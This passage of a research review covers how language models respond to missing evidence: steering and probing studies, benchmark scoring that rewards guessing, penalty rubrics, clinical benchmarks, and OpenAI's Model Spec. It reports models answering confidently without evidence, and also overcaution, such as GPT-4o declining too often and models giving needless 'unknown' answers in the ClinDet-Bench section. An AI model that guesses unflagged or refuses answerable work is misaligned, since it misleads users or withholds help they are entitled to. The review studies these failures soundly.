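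The third phase intervened on another model, Gemma 3 27B, because steering requires access to a model's activations. The researchers averaged the model's activations over 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and over 25 it had answered with low confidence, then used the difference between the two averages as the steering pattern. Without steering, the model declined to answer 28.2% of 500 other questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Of the questions it answered, the model got 59.2% right when steered toward low confidence and 53.7% right when steered toward high confidence, so the many additional abstentions made the remaining answers only slightly more reliable.

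Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But they defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. Steering may therefore have directly made the model more or less likely to decline, without changing a more general estimate of whether the answer was right.

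In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was overcautious. When its first-phase confidence was 80%, it declined about half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma rarely declined under the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

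This study used only answerable questions, so it shows how models respond to doubt about an answer, not how they detect an unanswerable question. Wagner found in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters that confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but barely differed between wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions.

### Probing for imagined images

*Mirage Probes* examines whether models that invent answers about missing images, as in Asadi and colleagues' tests, also rely on guesses when they do receive the image. The researchers labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and non-mirage if the model expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer when the image was missing. They then trained probes to predict the label from activations recorded with the image present.

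In two open models, with 2 and 32 billion parameters, simple probes were right 57% to 75% of the time on balanced test sets, where guessing would give 50%. The labels are imperfect because a model can guess the correct answer without the image, then reach the same answer by using the image.

Other probes, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached up to 97%. This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers recorded activations while the model processed its own reply. The activations without the image therefore reflect whether that reply reported a problem, which is what the label is based on.

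The researchers argue that models fail in two separate ways, by forming a false internal picture or by answering from patterns in the text. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where nearly all the questions with mirage-like responses seemed to require the image. On the other two benchmarks, only about half to 58% of such questions did. If mixing the two failures made probing harder, training probes only on questions that require the image should have helped, but it did not. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they did not test it by intervention.

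### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments used open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, since outside researchers can't inspect or steer the activations of most commercial models. The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's own researchers studied. In the confidence study, the steering evidence comes only from Gemma, and the GPT-4o results are based on its outputs and on changes to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their classifier on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and accuracy on new datasets rose by 6.3 points on average. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

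*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured how well both techniques transfer between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. When applied to another model, a probe kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of that model's own probe. A transferred steering pattern increased abstentions on uncertain errors by only 30% to 79% as much as the target model's own pattern did. Many models may therefore contain similar information, even if an intervention has to be adapted to each one.

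Steering also did little to reduce confident errors. Steering each model toward "unknown" with its own pattern turned 18 to 44 percentage points of its uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2 to 5 points of its confident ones.

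## How grading rewards guessing, and what a stated penalty changes

Experiments on activations show how a model comes to answer instead of declining, but they don't explain why so many models tend to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this tendency to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text, which leads it to make false statements about rarely mentioned facts. Later, developers refine and compare models using tests that reward guessing. The four authors, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*.

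### Facts that appear only once

A model that has only been pretrained will complete "Her birthday is" with a date, even if the correct date was not in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that wrong answers like this would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes and many examples of "I don't know".

The proof links writing to a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if one accepts every statement to which it gives more than a set probability. Roughly,

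rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier

The classifier does well on spelling, which follows patterns, but badly on birthdays, because a person's name gives no clue to which of the 365 dates is correct. A model that can't tell the correct date from the others will also write false dates.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears only once in the training text gives a more specific estimate of the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

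The exact bound subtracts several terms, including 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For birthdays, this term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the term is 2 and the bound is useless (a separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions). The bound also assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text, as they tend to after pretraining. Post-training can bring a model's error rate below the bound by teaching it to decline to answer, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why the errors persist.

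### Why guessing never loses

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Students face the same incentive in an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower score in the ordinary test came from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

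### The penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and declining still earns 0. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). To make a chosen confidence threshold t the break-even point, set

L = t/(1 − t)

because L/(1 + L) then equals t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. One that is 90% likely to be right would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer.

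Giving t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If declining earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

In the archive of 200 patient files, 80 don't mention smoking, and "no" is right for 50 of them. The table shows the total score for each way of handling those 80 files, assuming the model reads the other 120 correctly.

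| Treatment of silent files | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "no" | 170 | 140 | 80 |
| Answer "yes" | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer "unknown" | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A "no" is 62.5% likely to be right, so answering "no" still scores better on average than not answering if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but worse if the penalty is 3. The right penalty depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

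### How well-known benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, including the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the programming tasks of SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user may receive 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply that contains made-up facts receives 5 or 6.

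Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more specialized hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks, which developers use to choose between models, reward guessing. They want those benchmarks scored differently.

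### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adjust how cautiously it answers to a penalty it isn't told about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, in which the prompt states how the test scores errors and abstentions. They tested four models this way on SimpleQA. The table shows the average score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
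|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model did better when given the rule. With one exception, the models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered far too often at high thresholds. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

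The researchers also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines to answer if they are inconsistent. Without a stated rule, the method reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the method improved the score at every penalty, including zero.

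The researchers used a different method at zero. Because declining could earn nothing there, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gain of 1 to 2 points therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that declining can raise accuracy.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model that declines more often after reading a scoring rule may be applying the rule's threshold or only reacting to a prompt that mentions declining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished these two explanations. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training. Each prompt stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Half the prompts added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

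The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 factual questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 come from an additional test of larger models.

| Model | Threshold only | Threshold and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% / 70% / 68% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
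| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% / 4% / 3% | 82% / 76% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention, and without the line, abstention even fell by 5.5 percentage points. With no scoring rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

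Models that already abstain 93% of the time have little room to abstain more. They could also be following the rule but be underconfident, with confidence below 50% on nearly every question. The results without the line are harder to explain. A model with fixed confidence should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. On average, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of the questions, and one did it on 40%. The test can't rule out that stating a different threshold changes a model's confidence.

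Moon then tested the models without requiring them to judge their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, but the table shows that the threshold had little effect when these two models answered questions themselves.

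Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability. The software kept the answer only if this probability was above the threshold. It kept 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers at the three thresholds, and at 0.5 it scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" prompt. As with the decision model Jev, the settings didn't always work on other data. When Moon set the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another at a threshold of 0.75, the software scored worse than always declining to answer.

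These results don't contradict those for Gemini 3 Pro and the other commercial models, which did decline to answer more often at higher thresholds. GPT-4o did too in Kumaran and colleagues' tests, though it was overcautious. Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters. Small models seem to react mainly to the wording, and larger commercial ones partly to the number.

### Penalties when no option is right

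Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, stated a penalty for wrong answers and deleted the right option from each question. They used 1,118 mathematics questions, each left with nine wrong options. A right answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and "ABSTAIN" would earn 0. The main prompt also included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid.

Nine models still chose a wrong option 10% to 52% of the time. Some of these errors could come from not knowing the answer, so the table shows how often each of four of these models chose a wrong option on questions it had answered correctly in every run when the right option was present.

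| Model | Told to abstain if no option is valid, penalty of 0.5 / 1 / 2 | Told only the scoring rule, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% / 9% / 10% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13% / 13% / 13% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28% / 28% / 27% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47% / 46% / 46% | 76% |

Quadrupling the penalty made almost no difference, while the instruction cut the errors by about a third to two thirds. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems that the models disobeyed. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses L, the break-even confidence is L/(4 + L), which is 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties, so changing the penalty should matter only when the model's confidence in an option lies between 11% and 33%. Under all three penalties, a model should decline if it has worked out the answer and found that it isn't listed, and should choose a wrong option if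 it mistakes that option for the answer.

Like Moon's "I abstain" line, the instruction worked by making clear what the user wanted. The explanation above can't account for the instruction's effect, because the points stayed the same and a model that fully understood the scoring rule would already have had a reason to abstain.

### Guesses that look like ordinary answers

In most of these tests, the model is told that declining is acceptable. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that lack a necessary detail, using a prompt that only asks for an accurate and concise answer. It used two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one without its main subject. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

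The table shows the combined results of five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or asked for the detail | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% | 39% | 2% | 39% |
| Detail missing | 32% | 35% | 34% | 52% |

The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Many guesses were right, partly because some shortened questions still contained strong clues. The wording of the answers gave users little warning that the models were guessing. A hedge such as "I think" appeared in 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing context or the subject they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

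Some evidence was also missing from the experiment by accident. Fourteen questions came from a multiple-choice exam and asked "Which of the following...", but the prompt left out the options. Even in the version that was meant to be complete, the models attempted an answer in 61 of 70 cases, and 92% of those answers were wrong.

Two people scored the models' replies and agreed closely, but both marked most requests for the missing detail as incorrect. Before the final analysis, Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI model and relabelled 247 as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to incomplete questions, and they make up all but one of the abstentions in the table's second row. If all 238 had counted as wrong answers, the error rate for incomplete questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%. The first scoring treated "Which chief do you mean?" the same as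 naming the wrong tribe, which is the practice that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Sadi and colleagues note that the guessing fits the theory about grading. They didn't test the theory, because they didn't compare models trained with different scoring rules.

### Gaps in health records

A penalty can guide a model only if the model has a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested whether such estimates improve when the prompt draws attention to missing data. Ten models received laboratory results for up to 5,000 hospital patients and estimated the probability of a stay longer than a week, death in hospital, or readmission within 30 days.

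The ordinary prompt left out any test without a result. A second prompt listed these tests as not measured, a third included an instruction to consider why measurements might be missing, and a fourth did both. The missing results carried information, because doctors tend to order a test when they suspect a problem. A standard statistical model made better predictions when its inputs included which tests were missing.

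Drawing attention to the gaps had inconsistent effects on the language models. It improved GPT-OSS 20B's calibration for long stays but worsened it for deaths, and it raised Qwen3-14B's calibration error by more than 50%. Larger models tended to benefit more, but with only ten models this pattern could be due to chance.

A model can treat a missing test result as evidence. In one reply, GPT-OSS 20B put the chance of a long stay at 30% for a 42-year-old patient with no result for lactate, which rises in severe infections. It inferred that the doctors hadn't suspected such an infection and counted this as reassuring. That is more careful than assuming a normal lactate result, and it may well be right, but the inference depends on why the test is missing. If the hospital had run out of test kits, the result would be missing regardless of the patient's condition.

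### A leaderboard that penalises wrong answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a public benchmark that does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without documents or web search. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions score 0. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so a guess breaks even when it has a 50% chance of being right. The prompt describes admitting ignorance as better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty, so this isn't an open rubric. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't fully right.

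In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so the improvement isn't due to an easier test.

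Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Based on the published scores, it got about 22% of the questions wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The next table uses these figures to show what the same answers would earn with other penalties.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | about 45 |

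When Fable 5.1 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Carbon. Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.1 might decline more often if the prompt stated a penalty of 3, so the last column doesn't predict how it would do in an open-rubric test.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This weighting still discourages wild guesses. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and a tenth wrong, and declines the rest. Guessing on another tenth of the questions would slightly raise its index score if 60% of those guesses were right, and lower it if only 50% were. At least one prominent ranking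 has moved away from the practice that Kalai and colleagues found in 2025.

### Which way a guess leans

The argument about grading explains why a model guesses, but not why it guesses "no" when a record doesn't mention something, or "melanoma" when a photo is missing. An ordinary test gives a false "no" and a false "yes" the same score, 0 points.

Grading on accuracy helps explain why errors fall mostly on one side. A model maximises its accuracy by always giving the more probable answer, even if that answer is only modestly more probable. In the 80 silent files, always answering "no" gets 50 right. Answering "no" to a random 50 files and "yes" to the other 30 would match the true mix of patients, but would get an average of only 42.5 right.

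Which answer the model guesses still depends on which one it assigns a higher probability, and other factors, such as the wording of the question, affect that probability. The needless "unknown" answers in ClosureBench are especially hard to attribute to a reward for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues prove which behaviour earns the highest score, but they didn't train the same model under two scoring rules to see whether its behaviour would change to match. Experiments that vary the reward during training come closer to testing this.

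A single penalty for all wrong answers doesn't correct a harmful lean either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of an error can matter, since overstating how much weight a lift can carry is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. A rubric could state two penalties. For a silent patient file, a false "no" might cost 2 points and a false "yes" 0.5:

Answer "no": 0.625 − 0.375 × 2 = −0.125

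Answer "yes": 0.375 − 0.625 × 0.5 ≈ +0.06

"Yes" now scores best, even though it is more likely to be wrong than "no". With a penalty of 1 for either error, "no" would earn 0.25 on average and "yes" would lose 0.25. To follow the two-penalty rule, a model would need to estimate accurately how many such patients smoke and weigh both penalties against that estimate. The small models that Moon tested barely responded to a single threshold, even when the prompt supplied the probability.

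## How a model should respond when evidence is missing

Tests usually let a model either answer or decline, but a model in ordinary use has more choices. If a patient's file doesn't mention smoking, the model could search the hospital's other records, ask the doctor, answer under a stated assumption, report only what the file does contain, give a probability, or decline. The best choice depends on whether anyone can find the missing fact, how much time and money that would take, and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

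### From looking it up to declining

Looking the fact up is the best first step when the model can easily reach a reliable source, because it takes none of the user's time. Asking the user is better when only they have the information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says the model should first try the context and trusted sources such as files and the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain.

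The document illustrates this with sample replies. A model asked for the population of Paraguay should search the web instead of quoting an old census from memory. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name. OpenAI rejects both the guess "It looks like ibuprofen" and a bare "I can't answer that", which doesn't tell the user what to do next.

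Questions take the user's time, so stating an assumption can be better when one reading is likely and a mistake is easy to correct. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. But if a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which of three teams the user means, unless it is already clear which one the user follows. The difference between these examples is small, since the model could also name one team and offer to switch. Any assumption has to be visible to the user. An investor living abroad could have spotted the error in the mutual fund answers described earlier if they had included "assuming you live in India".

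Sometimes the material answers only part of a question. A file may record that a patient smoked in 2019 but not whether the patient still does. Reporting the 2019 entry and the lack of later information about smoking tells the doctor more than answering "unknown", and it doesn't require a guess.

A probability is most useful to someone who will combine it with other information or who knows how much harm each error would cause. It should be based on evidence, such as a follow-up of similar patients. In 2025, OpenAI asked its models to express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer requested them, so a developer who needs a number should ask for one.

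A model should decline to answer when it can't find the fact, has nobody to ask and can't make a useful guess. One of OpenAI's examples is the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a text, and a model that hasn't memorised the hash has practically no chance of guessing it. The model should reply that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. It can give the hash of "hello", because that hash appears on many web pages.

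### Choosing by cost

A simple calculation can decide between answering and passing a case to a person. Suppose a false "no" costs 9, a false "yes" costs 1 and a referral costs 0.3. The unit could be money or hours of work, since only the ratios matter. If p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", the average costs are

Answer "no": 9p

Answer "yes": 1 − p

Refer to a person: 0.3

Referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.033 and 0.7. Above 0.7, "yes" is better because its expected loss, 1 − p, is below the 0.3 for referral. Below about 0.033, "no" is better because its expected loss, 9p, is below 0.3. If the model can't refer the case, it should switch from "no" to "yes" at p = 0.1, where 9p = 1 − p.

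| Probability of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Cost of "yes" | Cost of referral | Best choice | Best choice without referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.3 | "No" | "No" |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Refer | "No" |
| 0.375 | 3.38 | 0.63 | 0.3 | Refer | "Yes" |
| 0.80 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.3 | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The third row applies to the 80 patient files that don't mention smoking, since 30 of those patients smoke. Answering "no" for all 80 would result in a total penalty of 270, compared with 50 for answering "yes" and 24 for referring them all.

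A scoring rule that penalizes every wrong answer equally implies one confidence threshold for all answers, but when the penalties differ, each answer has its own threshold. In this example, the model needs 70% confidence to answer "yes" and almost 97% to answer "no".

The rule also shows when referral is not worth offering. A forced answer does worst at p = 0.1, where "yes" and "no" both have an average loss of 0.9, so a referral with a loss above 0.9 is never the best choice. If a model could look the fact up at a loss of 0.05, it should do so whenever p is between about 0.006 and 0.95, which covers nearly every case with any real doubt.

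A one-sided default can be a sound policy under this rule. If 1,000 patients' files don't mention a rare condition and 2% of those patients have it, answering "no" every time misses 20 patients, for a total penalty of 180. Referring all the files would bring a penalty of 300, and answering "yes" every time would bring 980. Always answering "no" therefore has the lowest penalty, even though all its errors are false "no" answers.

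The output should still mark the "no" as a default, for example as "no (assumed, not stated)", so that other users can apply their own rates and costs. The calculation holds only for this clinic and this use. If 5% of the patients at another hospital have the condition, the default costs 450 there and referral becomes cheaper. A false "no" also costs much more when a doctor is about to prescribe a drug that is dangerous for people with the condition. If that cost is 100, the default costs 2 per patient, almost seven times as much as a referral.

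### When the missing fact can't change the answer

When evidence is missing, a model should still draw a conclusion if every possible value of the missing item leads to the same one. *ClinDet-Bench*, published in February 2026, tests this with clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a threshold.

One of them, the CHADS₂ score, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of two or more means high risk. The table shows three hypothetical patients who have neither heart failure nor diabetes and whose notes don't mention blood pressure.

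| Patient | Possible score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, earlier stroke | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Aged 60, no earlier stroke | 0 or 1 | No |
| Aged 80, no earlier stroke | 1 or 2 | Can't be determined |

Let S_min be the lowest total the missing items allow, S_max the highest, and T the threshold. The criterion is met if S_min ≥ T and not met if S_max < T. The answer depends on the missing items only when S_min < T ≤ S_max.

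A physician wrote 94 synthetic cases for 16 such scores, some complete and some with items removed. Eight models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The researchers first asked each model to explain the scores, then tested it only on those it had explained correctly, so the errors can't be due to not knowing the rules. They used three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a cautious one that also told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. The cautious prompt also said that the user would go to prison for the model's mistakes.

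With complete information, the models were right in 93% to 100% of cases. The table shows how often they were right when some of it was missing. The three figures in each cell are for the plain, step-by-step and cautious prompts.

| Model | Remaining information was enough | Remaining information was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% / 81% / 85% | 11% / 57% / 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% / 97% / 97% | 34% / 38% / 47% |
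| GPT-4o | 82% / 79% / 86% | 57% / 60% / 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% / 100% / 100% | 43% / 50% / 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% / 100% / 93% | 57% / 60% / 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% / 81% / 62% | 64% / 73% / 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% / 96% / 89% | 32% / 36% / 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% / 84% / 72% | 62% / 73% / 69% |

Premature conclusions were the bigger problem, but most models also sometimes failed to reach a conclusion the notes supported. The physician classified the 125 errors the models made with the step-by-step prompt. In 102, the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item, most often by treating an unmentioned finding as absent, as in a closed-world reading. In 18 others, the model treated the missing information as a reason not to give a score, or chose the more severe category as a precaution.

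The researchers conclude that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases needless abstention, but their results show only a tendency. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy when information was insufficient had a correlation of −0.45 with accuracy when it was sufficient. Averaged over the models, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 45% to 56% on the insufficient cases and from 88% to 90% on the sufficient ones, although more than half of the first gain came from GPT-5.2. The added warning then raised accuracy to about 65% on the insufficient cases and lowered it to about 86% on the sufficient ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained 24 points on the insufficient cases between the plain and cautious prompts, with no loss on the sufficient ones. Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 32 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

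*ClinDet-Bench* requires the model to consider every possible value, however unlikely. For a 30-year-old whose notes omit only whether there was an earlier stroke, the CHADS₂ score could be 0 or 2, so the right answer in the benchmark would be "Unable to determine". If 1% of such patients have had a stroke, "no" is the better answer under the penalties in the earlier example, with an expected penalty of 0.09 against 0.3 for a referral. A model can combine the two methods by first checking whether the missing fact could change the answer, then weighing probabilities and penalties only if it could. Ordinary software can do the first step for an additive score by filling in the lowest possible values, then the highest.

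### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. One such situation is when a record lacks the relevant information and no instruction covers the gap. Honesty and transparency is one of the new text's five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

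In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings where it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that an earlier revision, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

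The 2025 version contains a rule of thumb that resembles the cost rule. The model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the doubt is greater or an error would do more harm. The ranking of outcomes mentioned earlier also separates hedged answers from confident ones. From best to worst, it is:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

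When to hedge depends on how far apart these outcomes are. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right scores 4q − 3 on average if it answers confidently and 1.8q − 1 if it hedges. Declining is best when q is below about 56%, hedging is best between 56% and 91%, and answering confidently is best above that. When a patient file doesn't contain the answer and "no" is 62.5% likely to be right, "probably not, but the file doesn't mention it" would score better than declining. But the ranking treats a false "no" and a false "yes" alike, and under the 9-to-1 weighting above, that reassuring reply could do more harm than good.

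OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The 2025 version of the Model Spec already contained that sentence. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

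### A format that accepts only "yes" or "no"

The hardest case is when the developer's software accepts only "yes" or "no" and the file doesn't mention smoking. The model can answer with just "yes" or "no", give one of those answers and flag the missing evidence somewhere the format has room for it, or break the format.

OpenAI's 2025 examples cover each part of this conflict but don't settle it. In one, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war and permits only "Yes" or "No". The model should answer "Yes", and a longer discussion is a violation, but the model isn't missing evidence in this case. In another, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. It is acceptable for the model to reply that it is flipping an imaginary coin and landing on "YES", which gives the user an answer and makes clear that the choice is arbitrary.

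A model can flag an assumption without breaking the required output format. Suppose a developer asks for a JavaScript program and wants only valid code as output, but doesn't specify where the program will run. A question from the model would break the format. The model should assume a common environment, Node.js, and state this in a code comment, which the computer ignores but a programmer can read. Similarly, a form for patient data could include a second field to mark whether a value was "stated" or "assumed".

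Without such a field, strict compliance is honest if everyone who reads the output knows what "no" means. When a developer writes "If not stated, answer no", the "no" means "no or not stated", and a model that follows the instruction doesn't mislead the developer. But the answer may mislead a doctor who later sees "no" in a patient's record and takes it as a finding. The model often has no information about who will read its output. OpenAI notes that a model used through a developer's software can't detect whether there is a separate end user.

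The levels of authority in the 2025 document support the same conclusion. The advice on expressing uncertainty was a guideline, which context alone could override, but only an explicit instruction could override the rule against misleading people, including by leaving out important information. On that reading, a model can leave out its uncertainty in a yes/no field, but the format doesn't permit an answer that the model expects to mislead. OpenAI did allow one exception, in which the model may falsely answer "NO" about having seen a system message marked as strictly confidential if a user tries to get its wording and demands "YES or NO".

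Breaking the format can be the right choice when an unflagged error would be serious and a person will see the unusual output. According to the 2025 text, a model that can't fulfil an instruction should be explicit about this and follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. For example, a model can't report what a file records about smoking if the file has no information about it.

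The effect of replying "unknown" depends on the software that receives the reply. A strict program will reject it, and someone will have to look at the file. If the repair adds a loss of 0.2 and the referral adds 0.3, the total of 0.5 is still less than the loss of 0.63 from the best forced answer for a file that doesn't mention smoking. But if one invalid reply stops the processing of all 200 files, the damage could easily outweigh the benefit. A program that searches the reply for the letters "no" is worse still, because it will find them in "unknown" and record a non-smoker.

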